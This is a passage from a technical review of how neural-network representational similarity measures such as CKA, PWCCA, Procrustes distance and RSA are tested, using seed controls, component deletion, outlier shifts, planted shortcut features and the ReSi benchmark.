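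The width of the layers may also have hurt CCA. The first layers of these networks have 16 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 neurons if every position counts separately. Kornblith and colleagues used the 50,000 training pictures, so the chance level of mean squared CCA between a narrow layer and one of these wide ones would be about 0.33. Two copies of the 64-neuron layer that share only ten directions would score 10/64, or 0.16, so CCA would match the narrow layer to an unrelated wide one. This would explain how mean CCA could do worse than guessing, and why CCA methods did better on the transformers, whose layers all have the same width.

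Either way, the test undermines the early reports. If an index can't identify the matching layer, its low score for that layer is poor evidence that the two copies have little in common, and the difference in the middle layers looks like a false negative. The SVCCA paper also supports this reading. Raghu and colleagues kept only the 25 directions that were most similar across two seeds, out of 512 in a fully connected layer, and the network was almost as accurate as before. Most of what the layer contributed to the task was therefore common to both seeds.

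Wang and colleagues' result still holds in a narrower form. Most individual neurons in one copy have no close equivalent among combinations of the other copy's neurons, and a high CKA doesn't contradict that.

### Layers that are hard to tell apart

CKA's lead did not carry over to the 2019 transformers, where PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points. Balogh and Jelasity later trained ten copies each of ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, ViT-Ti, on CIFAR-10. Linear CKA identified 96 per cent of the layers in ResNet-18 but only 35 per cent in ViT-Ti. Procrustes distance identified 19 per cent in ResNet-18 and 18 per cent in ViT-Ti. PWCCA identified 12.5 per cent (one in eight) in ResNet-18 and 8.3 per cent (one in twelve) in ViT-Ti, the same scores as selecting one layer every time.

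A low result can mean that the index is poor or that the expectation is wrong. Training doesn't require two networks to carry out the same step at the same depth. Transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it, so the representation changes gradually from layer to layer, as *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) describes. One copy could complete a step in layer 4 and another in layer 5 without affecting the final output.

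In some networks many layers are also nearly identical. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) examined a 12-layer language model that generates text by filling in masked words. Linear CKA was only 0.16 between layers 5 and 6, but averaged 0.998 among layers 6 to 12. If a second copy had the same structure, an index could match the first five layers perfectly and still do no better than chance on the last seven. It would score about 50 per cent, even though its wrong answers would pair layers that are nearly identical. Kornblith and colleagues saw something similar in a convolutional network they made eight times deeper. More than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

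Residual connections can't be the only cause, because ResNet-18 has them too. But its blocks are easier to tell apart, because there are only eight of them and the resolution and number of channels change at several points in the network. The blocks of a vision transformer all have the same shape.

A different index can help settle whether the layers correspond. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) ran the test in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* on five seeds each of GPT-2 small (12 layers) and GPT-2 medium (24 layers).

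| Index | GPT-2 small, % correct | GPT-2 medium, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 16 | 7 |
| SVCCA | 50 | 44 |
| Linear CKA | 69 | 61 |
| Relative representations | 87 | 78 |
| ITDA | 88 | 89 |

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2022, describe each input by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of other inputs. ITDA builds a dictionary for each layer from that layer's activations. It goes through a text and adds a word's activation whenever the existing dictionary can't reconstruct it well. Each entry is labeled with the text and word it came from. The similarity of two layers is the number of labels that appear in both dictionaries divided by the number that appear in at least one.

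ITDA matched almost nine in ten layers in GPT-2, so layers do mostly correspond across seeds there, and most of CKA's mistakes are failures of the method. CKA may make these mistakes because a few inputs with very large activations can dominate linear CKA, whereas cosine similarity ignores the length of each activation vector. Nobody has shown that layers correspond across seeds in ViT-Ti, so the 35 per cent result there could reflect either a failure of the method or a real lack of correspondence. Hernandez and colleagues also expected a one-to-one match between layers and did not find it with stitching, but stitching has problems that a later section describes.

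### The right layer with the wrong score

An index can pass the layer identification test even if all its scores are far too high. For example, replacing every score s with 0.9 + 0.1s would give unrelated layers scores of at least 0.9 without changing the test result.

Results from Cui and colleagues show that this problem arises in practice. They compared five copies of ResNet-18 and found that both ordinary and deconfounded CKA matched every layer to its counterpart. But for the same pair of random networks, ordinary CKA was 0.99 and deconfounded CKA was 0.43, and the layer-matching test gives no reason to prefer either value.

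Two networks could also pass the test without having learned anything, because very wide untrained networks of the same design have almost the same table of dot products at a given depth, whatever their random weights. Kornblith and colleagues also found that CKA between seeds approaches 1 as networks get wider, sooner in early layers than in late ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because they used 10,000 pictures, and even a participation ratio of 500 would give a floor of only 0.05. But some of the rise could be similarity that wide networks have before training, which could be measured by comparing untrained pairs of each width.

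Seeds can also provide a test that compares scores across pairs of networks. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes how the ReSi benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues does this. It takes many copies of one model, trained with different seeds, and computes two numbers for each pair of copies f and g: the similarity of their last hidden layers, and

|accuracy of f − accuracy of g|

An index does well if the pairs of networks it scores as more similar tend to differ less in accuracy, as measured by a rank correlation. Two networks can have equal accuracy and still make mistakes on different inputs, so a second version of the test compares their predictions input by input. Both versions use more information than a test based only on which layer scores highest. But replacing every score s with 0.9 + 0.1s leaves a rank correlation unchanged, so neither version shows whether 0.8 is a high score.

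### Seeds of language models

Recent studies of language models mostly report that networks trained from different seeds have similar large-scale organisation. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models with three seeds each, computed CKA between all the layers within each model, and found that the tables differed little from seed to seed. This compares the seeds only indirectly, because each table describes how one model's layers relate to each other, and two models could have the same table while representing the inputs quite differently. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the attention heads of four small models respond to shifts in the data. The maps had the same overall shape, with some differences that the study did not explain. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that layers at similar depths match even between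 language models of different designs.

The clearest evidence that seeds can lead to different solutions comes from the models' outputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied five seeds of each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. For two seeds with probabilities p and q, they measured the disagreement in a given context by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

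Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) )

summed over all tokens w, and then averaged it over 4,662 positions in a varied collection of text. It is 0 when the two seeds make identical predictions.

The disagreement hardly changed for the first 16 steps of training, while all the models still gave every token about the same probability. It then fell sharply until about step 256, as the models learned how common each token is. It rose sharply between steps 256 and 2,000, when the models began to use context, each in its own way. After that it fell slowly, and faster in larger models. The smallest models finished with about as much disagreement as they started with, although their predictions improved throughout.

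The choice of measure matters for outputs as much as for representations. Earlier studies had correlated the probabilities that different seeds gave to the correct tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that this correlation would be near 0 for two untrained models, even though both spread their probability almost evenly and so make almost the same predictions. The divergence correctly measures them as nearly identical.

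Different outputs weaken the assumption behind the control, but they don't prove that the hidden layers differ, because the difference could arise in the last step from representation to prediction. At the end of training, the seeds' outputs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before training. A low similarity score between two seeds of a small language model could therefore be correct if the inputs contain many rare tokens.

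## Deleting or moving known parts of a representation

Researchers can edit one representation by a known amount and compare the result with the original. This avoids the uncertainty over what two networks trained from different random seeds share. Researchers still have to decide whether the edit matters, usually by testing how well the network performs after it, or how well a simple classifier trained on the layer does.

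*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) evaluates similarity indices using two terms from statistics, sensitivity and specificity. An index is sensitive if its score changes when an edit affects behaviour, and specific if its score stays about the same when an edit does not. Poor sensitivity leads to false positives, because the score stays high after an edit has destroyed what the representations shared. Poor specificity leads to false negatives.

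### Deleting principal components from BERT

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues used BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. They deleted a layer's principal components one by one, starting with those with the least variance. At each stage they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of sentences from the remaining components. With the last layer intact, the probe was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

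They also needed a yardstick for each index. They counted a deletion as detected once the edited layer was further from the original than the same layer in a copy of BERT trained from another seed. These are the results for the last layer:

| Index | Components deleted before detection | Components left | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
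| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the deletion, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

PWCCA did best in the deletion test but failed the specificity test. Ding and colleagues compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network, and Procrustes distance could distinguish layers four or five apart. The large distance between seeds also raised the threshold PWCCA had to cross to detect a deletion, which makes its early detection more impressive.

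The formulas explain CKA's late detection. Deleting components leaves the others as they were, so the scores depend only on the variances λᵢ:

CKA(original, edited) = √( Σ λᵢ² over the components kept / Σ λᵢ² over all components )

Bures similarity(original, edited) = √( Σ λᵢ over the components kept / Σ λᵢ over all components )

For representations scaled to norm 1, the squared Procrustes distance is 2 minus twice the Bures similarity. In the previous section's example, ten of a layer's 100 directions carried 90 per cent of the variance. Deleting the 90 weaker directions leaves CKA at 0.999 and Bures similarity at 0.95. Mean CCA drops to 0.10 if the sum of correlations is still divided by the original 100.

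In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast when they replaced a single component with noise of equal variance. CKA fell in proportion to the square of the component's variance, while Bures similarity fell in proportion to the variance itself. For example, if one component carries half the variance and ten others carry 5 per cent each, replacing one of the ten lowers CKA to 0.99 and Bures similarity to 0.95. Their formulas for these drops matched the scores for five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys.

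CKA also responds weakly to small changes of any kind. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives that the first-order effects of a small added change cancel between CKA's numerator and denominator. For example, if the change is orthogonal to the original table of dot products and a tenth of its size, CKA is still 0.995.

Cloos and colleagues then adjusted random numbers until their similarity to a monkey recording was close to its maximum. In one experiment, a rule determined whether the monkeys had to attend to the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even with CKA near 1, a classifier could not read the current rule from the artificial data as well as from the real recording. When they adjusted the numbers to satisfy two indices at once, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but Procrustes scores could still vary widely when CKA was high.

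### Rank correlations with behaviour

A threshold test gives one result per index. For a finer comparison, Ding and colleagues devised the rank-correlation test that the ReSi benchmark later extended. They collected representations that differed in seed, depth or deleted components and chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. They checked whether representations further from the reference, as measured by each index, also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations.

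| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT | Question-answering probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer, BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds, BERT | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
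| Both training seeds, BERT | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer, ResNet-14 | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.49 | 0.51 | n/a |
| Seed and layer, ResNet-14 | House-number probe | 0.36 | 0.37 | n/a |
| Seed, ResNet-14 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.06 | 0.06 | n/a |

PWCCA has no scores for images because the image models' layers had more neurons than there were inputs. Procrustes distance, which most earlier work had ignored, scored close to the best index in nearly every row.

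The row on misleading sentence pairs covers 100 models that started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning. Their accuracy was about equal on ordinary sentence pairs but ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on pairs designed to defeat a word-matching shortcut. All three indices partly tracked these differences, even though Ding and colleagues had computed the indices on ordinary sentences. So some of the sensitivity to seed that counted against PWCCA in the first test reflected real differences in behaviour.

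The correlations behind these averages vary widely between layers. Ding and colleagues found that in BERT's last layer, the correlation with accuracy on the misleading pairs was 0.19 for CKA and 0.57 for PWCCA, but in layers 6 and 7, CKA's correlation was slightly higher than PWCCA's.

Ding and colleagues offer the tests on antonyms, numerical reasoning and corrupted pictures as a challenge set because every index did badly on them. The failure is clearest for the last two. On the 19 kinds of picture corruption, the correlation for Procrustes distance ranged from −0.23 to 0.17. On antonyms it was between 0.2 and 0.35 in most layers, which would be statistically significant if the 100 models were independent, but they were not, because they came from only ten pretraining seeds.

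A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the index is at fault. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in the challenge set.

### Moving a few inputs

Deleting weak components affects the probe more than it affects CKA, but the opposite can also happen. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that shifting the representations of some inputs can lower CKA drastically even if a classifier gives every input the same label as before.

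Let X be a centred representation of n inputs. Move a fraction ρ of the inputs a distance c in one direction and leave the rest in place. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the edited version approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / (average ‖x‖²) · √PR(X)

Here m is the mean of the moved inputs' original activations, and PR is the participation ratio. The result follows in four steps:

1. When c is very large, nearly all the variance in the edited version comes from the gap between moved and unmoved inputs. Its table of dot products becomes proportional to ggᵀ, where g is a list with 1 − ρ for each moved input and −ρ for each unmoved one.
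2. CKA therefore approaches ‖Xᵀg‖² / (‖g‖² · ‖XXᵀ‖).
3. Because X is centred, Xᵀg equals nρm. The squared length of g is nρ(1 − ρ).
4. ‖XXᵀ‖ equals n times the average squared length of an activation vector, divided by √PR(X). Substituting these values gives the formula.

The direction of the move has dropped out, so CKA falls just as far when the next layer ignores that direction.

For a single outlier, ρ = 1/n. If its original activation vector had average length, the limit is √PR(X)/(n − 1), which is about 0.0004 for 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 20. This equals the average CKA after random re-pairing when the second representation has a participation ratio of 1. A single input can thus make two otherwise identical representations look unrelated, but it has to move a long way. With these numbers, CKA is still about 0.71 when the outlier lies 47 average lengths away in a direction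 the other inputs don't use. With 1,000 inputs, CKA drops to the same value at about 15 lengths.

This outlier does not affect debiased CKA, because only the outlier's dot product with itself changes, and the correction removes that entry from the table. Debiased CKA is affected when two or more inputs move together, because their dot product with each other grows too.

Davari and colleagues checked the theorem on 20,000 random points, half from each of two adjacent 1,000-dimensional cubes. When they moved one cube away from the other, linear CKA soon dropped below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11. CKA with a Gaussian kernel of ordinary width also fell, and only a very narrow kernel left the score unchanged.

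They argue that this move preserves local geometry, since no point moves relative to others in its own cube. But the centres of the cubes were only 1.1 apart before the move, and two points in the same cube are typically about 13 apart. Many of a point's nearest neighbours were therefore in the other cube, so the move changed local geometry as well as the distance between the cubes.

The second test is closer to practice. It used the last hidden layer of an image network trained on CIFAR-10, where linear boundaries separated the ten classes with about 91 per cent accuracy. Moving one whole class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries quickly lowered CKA towards 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90 per cent accuracy. Moving one picture out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, but the picture had to move much farther.

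### Blocks in CKA heat maps

Ordinary training can produce such outliers too. Researchers often display CKA between each pair of layers in a network as a heat map. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith reported in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) that the heat maps of very wide or deep image networks contain large bright blocks, in which many consecutive layers have nearly the same representation. In these layers, the first principal component explains most of the variance, and each layer passes it on to the next. Removing that component shrank the blocks.

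*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), a follow-up by the same three researchers, traced the component to a small group of images whose values on it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, and white backgrounds in a copy trained with another seed. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the original images did, while plain white images had much less effect.

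Removing the most dominant 10 per cent of the pictures from the comparison eliminated the blocks in all three copies that Nguyen and colleagues examined. In one copy, removing 1 per cent was enough.

The blocks reflect real similarity in how the layers represent a few pictures, but on the map it looks like similarity over the whole set. If, in each of two layers, the first component carries 90 per cent of the variance and 99 others share the rest equally, the comparison of the two first components determines more than 99.9 per cent of the CKA score. Copies trained from different seeds may also be more alike than their scores indicate, because different pictures dominate in each copy. Training methods that suppressed the blocks also made the copies more similar to each other.

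Neither correction from the earlier sections removes the blocks. Nguyen and colleagues already used a debiased estimate of CKA, but the blocks remained because the representations of the dominant pictures point in similar directions and so have large dot products with one another. Shuffling doesn't help either, because the average score after shuffling is close to 0 when one component dominates.

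Nguyen and colleagues also removed the blocks without reducing accuracy, by penalising networks during training whenever the first component explained more than 20 per cent of a layer's variance. Their results come from large networks trained on fairly small image datasets, where blocks are most common.

### Changing a heat map on purpose

Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce whatever CKA heat map they chose. They started from a trained image network and continued training it to keep its outputs close to the original ones while bringing its heat map close to a target. Whenever accuracy dropped too far, the procedure gave more weight to preserving the outputs.

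The original network had an accuracy of 85.9 per cent. Training it to make all its layers similar lowered accuracy to 85.5 per cent, and training it to make them all dissimilar lowered it to 85.4. The researchers also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a sword, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. When they gave wide ResNet-34 networks the map of a narrow one, the blocks disappeared and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

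Raising CKA generally hurt performance less than lowering it. In a vision transformer, making all the layers similar reduced performance by 0.2 points, while making them dissimilar reduced it by 3.5. The pattern was the same for CKA with a Gaussian kernel, where lowering it reduced performance by up to 4.2 points.

In the last hidden layer of the network with uniformly high similarity, Davari and colleagues found that training had moved part of one class far from all the other pictures, much as in their theorem. They had not specified how training should change the network's map.

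*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for language models trained to have low CKA. Their representations became dissimilar, but their outputs barely changed. The gradients for predicting the next token, which show how training on that task would adjust each layer, also kept a high CKA. In image classifiers, the same training changed the gradients.

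These experiments show that a network's function doesn't determine its heat map. A published map is therefore weak evidence that two layers do the same job, or that wide networks need redundant layers. The experiments don't show that ordinary training often produces misleading maps. Davari and colleagues say that the problem may never arise in many applications, and they worry most about pretrained models whose training procedure is unknown. They recommend using several indices, including Procrustes distance. For block patterns, Nguyen and colleagues' test is more direct, because a researcher can redraw the map without the dominant inputs and see whether the pattern remains.

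### Very large activations in language models

Many language models have dominant inputs of their own. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B peaked at 30 to 40. In the middle layers of models with very large activations, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, whereas it took hundreds of components to explain as much in models without them.

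These activations tend to occur at predictable places in a text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found them at the first token in nearly all the models it tested, whatever the token was. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step transforms it the same way in every text. Full stops and line breaks can produce them in a similar way.

Enormous activations on the first token of a text can make CKA too high or too low. Suppose a researcher compares two models on texts of 128 tokens and uses every token as an input. If the first token of each text has an enormous activation in both models, CKA will be close to 1 however differently the models represent the other 127 tokens. If only one model has such activations, the formula for moved inputs gives a CKA of about 0.04, assuming the other model has a participation ratio of 20 and its first tokens have a mean activation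 of average length. Using only the last token of each text avoids this problem, but the last token is often a full stop.

To limit the effect of outliers, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five neurons with the highest variance before computing CKA, citing Davari and colleagues. Huh and colleagues cap extreme activations, and Shi and colleagues found that omitting this step could reverse the apparent trend of alignment with model size. Each precaution discards something the model computed, so scores with and without it measure different things. Reporting both scores would show how far a conclusion depends on the outliers.

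### Harmless for which task?

All these tests rely on a judgement about which edits matter, and an edit that is harmless for one task may be harmful for another. Moving one class of pictures away from the others in a direction that a linear classifier ignores does not affect the classifier, but it would change the results of a search for the most similar pictures. In most transformers it could also affect the next layer, because a normalisation step rescales each activation vector, so a huge value in one direction shrinks the values in other directions.

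Davari and colleagues partly addressed this by testing their altered networks on corrupted pictures. The original network's average accuracy was 66.0 per cent, and the altered ones' was between 65.5 and 66.0. This test covers more kinds of picture but the same ten classes. A single accuracy figure can hide large differences. The BERT models scored about the same on ordinary sentences but differed by almost 60 points on misleading ones.

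One response is to average over tasks. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, define a task as any list of target numbers, one for each input. They fit the best linear readout from each representation to these targets and measure how well the outputs of the two readouts agree. This agreement, averaged over random tasks and normalised, equals linear CKA if the fit penalises large weights, and mean squared CCA if it penalises large outputs.

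A readout needs large weights to use a low-variance direction, so such directions have little effect on CKA. This gives another way to understand the BERT result. After most components of BERT's last layer were deleted, its readouts still agreed with those from the original layer on average across random tasks, but judging sentiment was not typical of those tasks. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the tasks on which two representations agree most and least, which could reveal a disagreement that the average hides.

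Another response is to define similarity without referring to tasks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls two representations similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. By this definition, moving a class of pictures would usually leave a representation similar to the original, because the move can be undone, while deleting components would usually not. But a usable version of the definition has to limit how a decoder may extract the information, and any such limit favours some tasks over others.

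## Networks trained on planted features

Researchers can also plant a feature in the training data, rather than edit the representation of a network that is already trained. For example, they can add a coloured dot to each picture, then train one group of networks on pictures where the dot's colour reveals the label and another on pictures where the colour is unrelated to the label. The two groups should learn to rely on different information, so an index should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

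### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde and colleagues built a large set of such tests, the ReSi benchmark, which was released in 2024 and published in 2025. It covers 24 similarity indices, 14 architectures and seven datasets of pictures, text and graphs. The graphs are sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, and the networks classify the items. Two of the six tests compare networks that differ only in seed, as an earlier section described. The other four are designed to impose an expected order of similarity.

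Shortcut features are cues planted in the data that can indicate an item's class. In pictures, the cue is a dot five pixels wide at a random position, with a different colour for each class. In text, it is an extra token at the start of the sentence, and in graphs, it is the label itself, included in the item's description. Each group consists of five networks with different seeds, trained on data with the same share of cues that indicate the correct class. For pictures, the shares are 0, 75 and 100 per cent. All the networks then process the same test set, in which the cues are random.

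**Label randomization.** The groups differ in how many training labels are random, and a network can only memorise random labels.

**Augmentation.** The groups differ in how much the researchers distorted the training data. They added noise to images; replaced, swapped or deleted words in text; and removed links from graphs.

**Layer monotonicity.** This test looks at the layers of a single network. For any layers i ≤ j < k ≤ l, it requires

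similarity(i, l) ≤ similarity(j, k)

because more processing separates the outer two layers than the inner two.

The first three tests use the area under the precision-recall curve as their main score. To compute it, Klabunde and colleagues list all pairs of networks from most to least similar. At each point in the list, precision is the share of pairs so far that come from the same group, and recall is the share of all same-group pairs found so far. The area is 1 if every same-group pair comes before every mixed pair. With three groups of five networks, 30 of the 105 pairs are same-group pairs, so a random ordering scores about 0.29. The layer monotonicity test instead uses the rank correlation between the similarity of two layers and their closeness in depth.

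The table shows the shortcut results for one classifier per domain: GraphSAGE for linked Flickr pictures, BERT for the sentiment of film reviews, and ResNet-18 for photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

| Index | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance, norm 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap, divided by the union | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
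| SVCCA | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| PWCCA | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

CKA separated the groups perfectly on graphs and images but did little better than chance on text. One possible reason is that the BERT networks started from different pretrained copies, so networks in the same group also differed in their pretraining. That difference may have outweighed the effect of the planted token.

The other tests produced similar reversals. In the layer test, PWCCA had a correlation of 1.00 for GraphSAGE and BERT but only 0.11 for ResNet-18. Across all tests, CKA ranked first on language, eighth on vision and eleventh on graphs. The union version of neighbour overlap ranked first on vision, and no index ranked first in all three domains.

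The rankings depend on assumptions about which networks should be alike, and some of these are doubtful. In the graph version of label randomization, each network received its own random labels, so the test relies on the assumption that five networks are alike after memorising five different sets of labels. An index that compares only how evenly two networks spread out their inputs scored 0.90 on this test, while CKA scored 0.66. But the first index fails the simplest negative control, because it ignores which inputs lie close together and so its score wouldn't change if one network's inputs were shuffled.

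Layer monotonicity also has exceptions. Nguyen and colleagues found blocks of nearly identical layers, within which distance in depth barely predicts similarity, so an index that describes these layers correctly could fail the test.

### High RSA scores for networks that use different cues

In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) used planted features as a negative control for RSA. They asked whether two systems that rely on different features could still get a high RSA score.

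The first example from Dujmović and colleagues uses no trained networks. One system measures the similarity of two inputs by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. In one set of points, inputs that were far apart also lay at a wide angle, and the two systems' similarity tables correlated strongly. In another set, distance and angle didn't increase together, and the correlation was low, although neither system had changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a mimic effect, and the dependence on the choice of inputs a modulation effect.

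They then produced both effects in VGG-16, an image network, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network on ordinary pictures and measure how far apart it places the ten classes.
2. Choose ten pixel positions, one for each class, so that the distances between positions correlate with the distances between classes.
3. Add the pixel for its class to every picture, and train a second network on the result.
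4. Train further networks with positions whose distances are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with those of the first network.

The ordinary network was equally accurate with and without the pixel. The other networks were perfect with it and close to chance without it, so they had evidently learned to classify by the pixel. When the test pictures contained the pixel, the RSA score between the network from step 3 and the ordinary network was still close to the score between two ordinary networks. The networks from step 4 scored much lower against the ordinary network. When the pixel was absent, all of these networks that had learned to use it scored low.

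Dujmović and colleagues also used this method with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. They chose the positions of a small patch to match the monkeys' responses. A network that relied entirely on the patch scored as high on similarity to those responses as a network trained on natural pictures.

In these experiments, the researchers had fitted the cue to the representation it was supposed to imitate, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Their last experiment, which used human brain scans, removed this objection because they positioned the pixels using only the tree of its six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. For example, they placed the pixels for living things close together, and within that group they also placed the pixels for faces close together. The resulting network also matched the score of one trained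 on natural pictures, while random positions gave a significantly lower score.

A table of distances can be easy to imitate. If a network responds only to the planted pixel, its table for six categories contains at most 15 different nonzero distances. Any cue that follows the same tree could produce a similar table. Many real cues might, because cats and dogs resemble each other in colour, texture and shape more than either resembles an aeroplane.

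These experiments weaken a common inference from published comparisons. Kriegeskorte, for example, had concluded that deep networks learn representations "highly similar to representations in human and nonhuman primate IT cortex". The measured agreement still stands, but the experiments show that it can't establish which features a network and a brain share. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that a confounding cue caused any particular published result.

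Someone who thinks a representation consists entirely of the relations between its parts could reply that the high scores are correct, because two systems with the same distances represent the world in the same way, whatever they respond to. But the modulation effect is still a problem for this view, because the same two systems score as similar on one set of pictures and dissimilar on another.

RSA's perfect score on the ReSi picture test differs from these results because the test pictures were different. Klabunde and colleagues gave the ReSi pictures random dots, so a network that relied on the dots would group the pictures differently from one that relied on the objects. Dujmović and colleagues left the cue in place, so both kinds of network grouped the pictures the same way. A researcher who suspects a confounding cue can therefore compare networks on inputs where the cue varies independently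 of everything else. Comparing pictures within a single category, as Koepke and colleagues did, would also reveal a network that relies only on the pixel, because the pixel is the same in all of them.

### Features with unequal variance

Planted features can also serve as a positive control if the experimenter requires two networks to compute the same things. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several independent features through separate outputs. In the simplest case, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd.

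A four-layer network learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs. To find out how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the layer's activations from the value of the feature and computed

variance explained = 1 − (average ‖activations − prediction‖²) / (average ‖activations‖²)

with the mean activation subtracted first. A follow-up paper, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, gives the result as over 50 per cent for the easy feature and about 5 per cent for the hard one.

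CKA weights directions by their variance, so a tenfold difference in variance between two features becomes a hundredfold difference in their contributions to the score. Suppose that in each of two networks the easy feature carries 50 per cent of the variance, the hard feature 5 per cent, and 45 other directions 1 per cent each, and that any directions the networks don't share are unrelated. Linear CKA is 0.97 if they share only the easy feature, 0.98 if they share both features, and 0.01 if they share only the hard feature.

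Lampinen and colleagues observed the same kind of distortion in RSA. They trained networks on different pairs of features, with five seeds per pair. Two networks that computed the same pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. In the follow-up, a network trained on an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone.

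Two causes explain most of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. First, networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed. Second, a network can compute a hard feature in more than one way. For example, it can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two methods need different intermediate results. When they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from all patterns of its inputs, the gap vanished.

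A low score is less clearly wrong when it has the second cause. It is a false negative about which features the networks compute, but it may be accurate about how they compute them. Lampinen and colleagues concede in the follow-up that the different patterns correspond to meaningful differences in computation.

The bias varies between architectures, so no fixed correction would remove it. In one experiment with pictures of single objects, convolutional networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape more strongly, although both had learned colour first. Rarer features and features that come later in a transformer's output also tended to account for less variance.

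Neuroscientists often use the similarity between two people's brains as a ceiling for how well any model could do. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) describes a criterion under which a model passes if it resembles a brain as much as another brain does. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on several hard features resembled networks trained on several easy features more than they resembled one another. A model could therefore reach the ceiling and still be unable to do what both brains can do.

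### Whether a network uses only the planted cue

The main weakness of all these designs is that planting a cue in the training data doesn't determine what a network learns. The network can ignore the cue or use it along with other information.

Klabunde and colleagues checked this by measuring accuracy on test data with random cues, where a network that relied on the cue should do badly. They discarded groups whose accuracies were too close together. But networks trained on ImageNet pictures with perfectly informative dots still classified roughly 60 per cent or more of the pictures correctly when the dots were random, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. These networks had clearly also learned a good deal about the objects.

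This does not invalidate the shortcut test, which only requires networks within a group to be more alike than networks from different groups. However, a high score between the groups does not count as a false positive, because all the networks recognise objects. Selecting groups by accuracy also means that they differ in performance, and an index might separate them for that reason.

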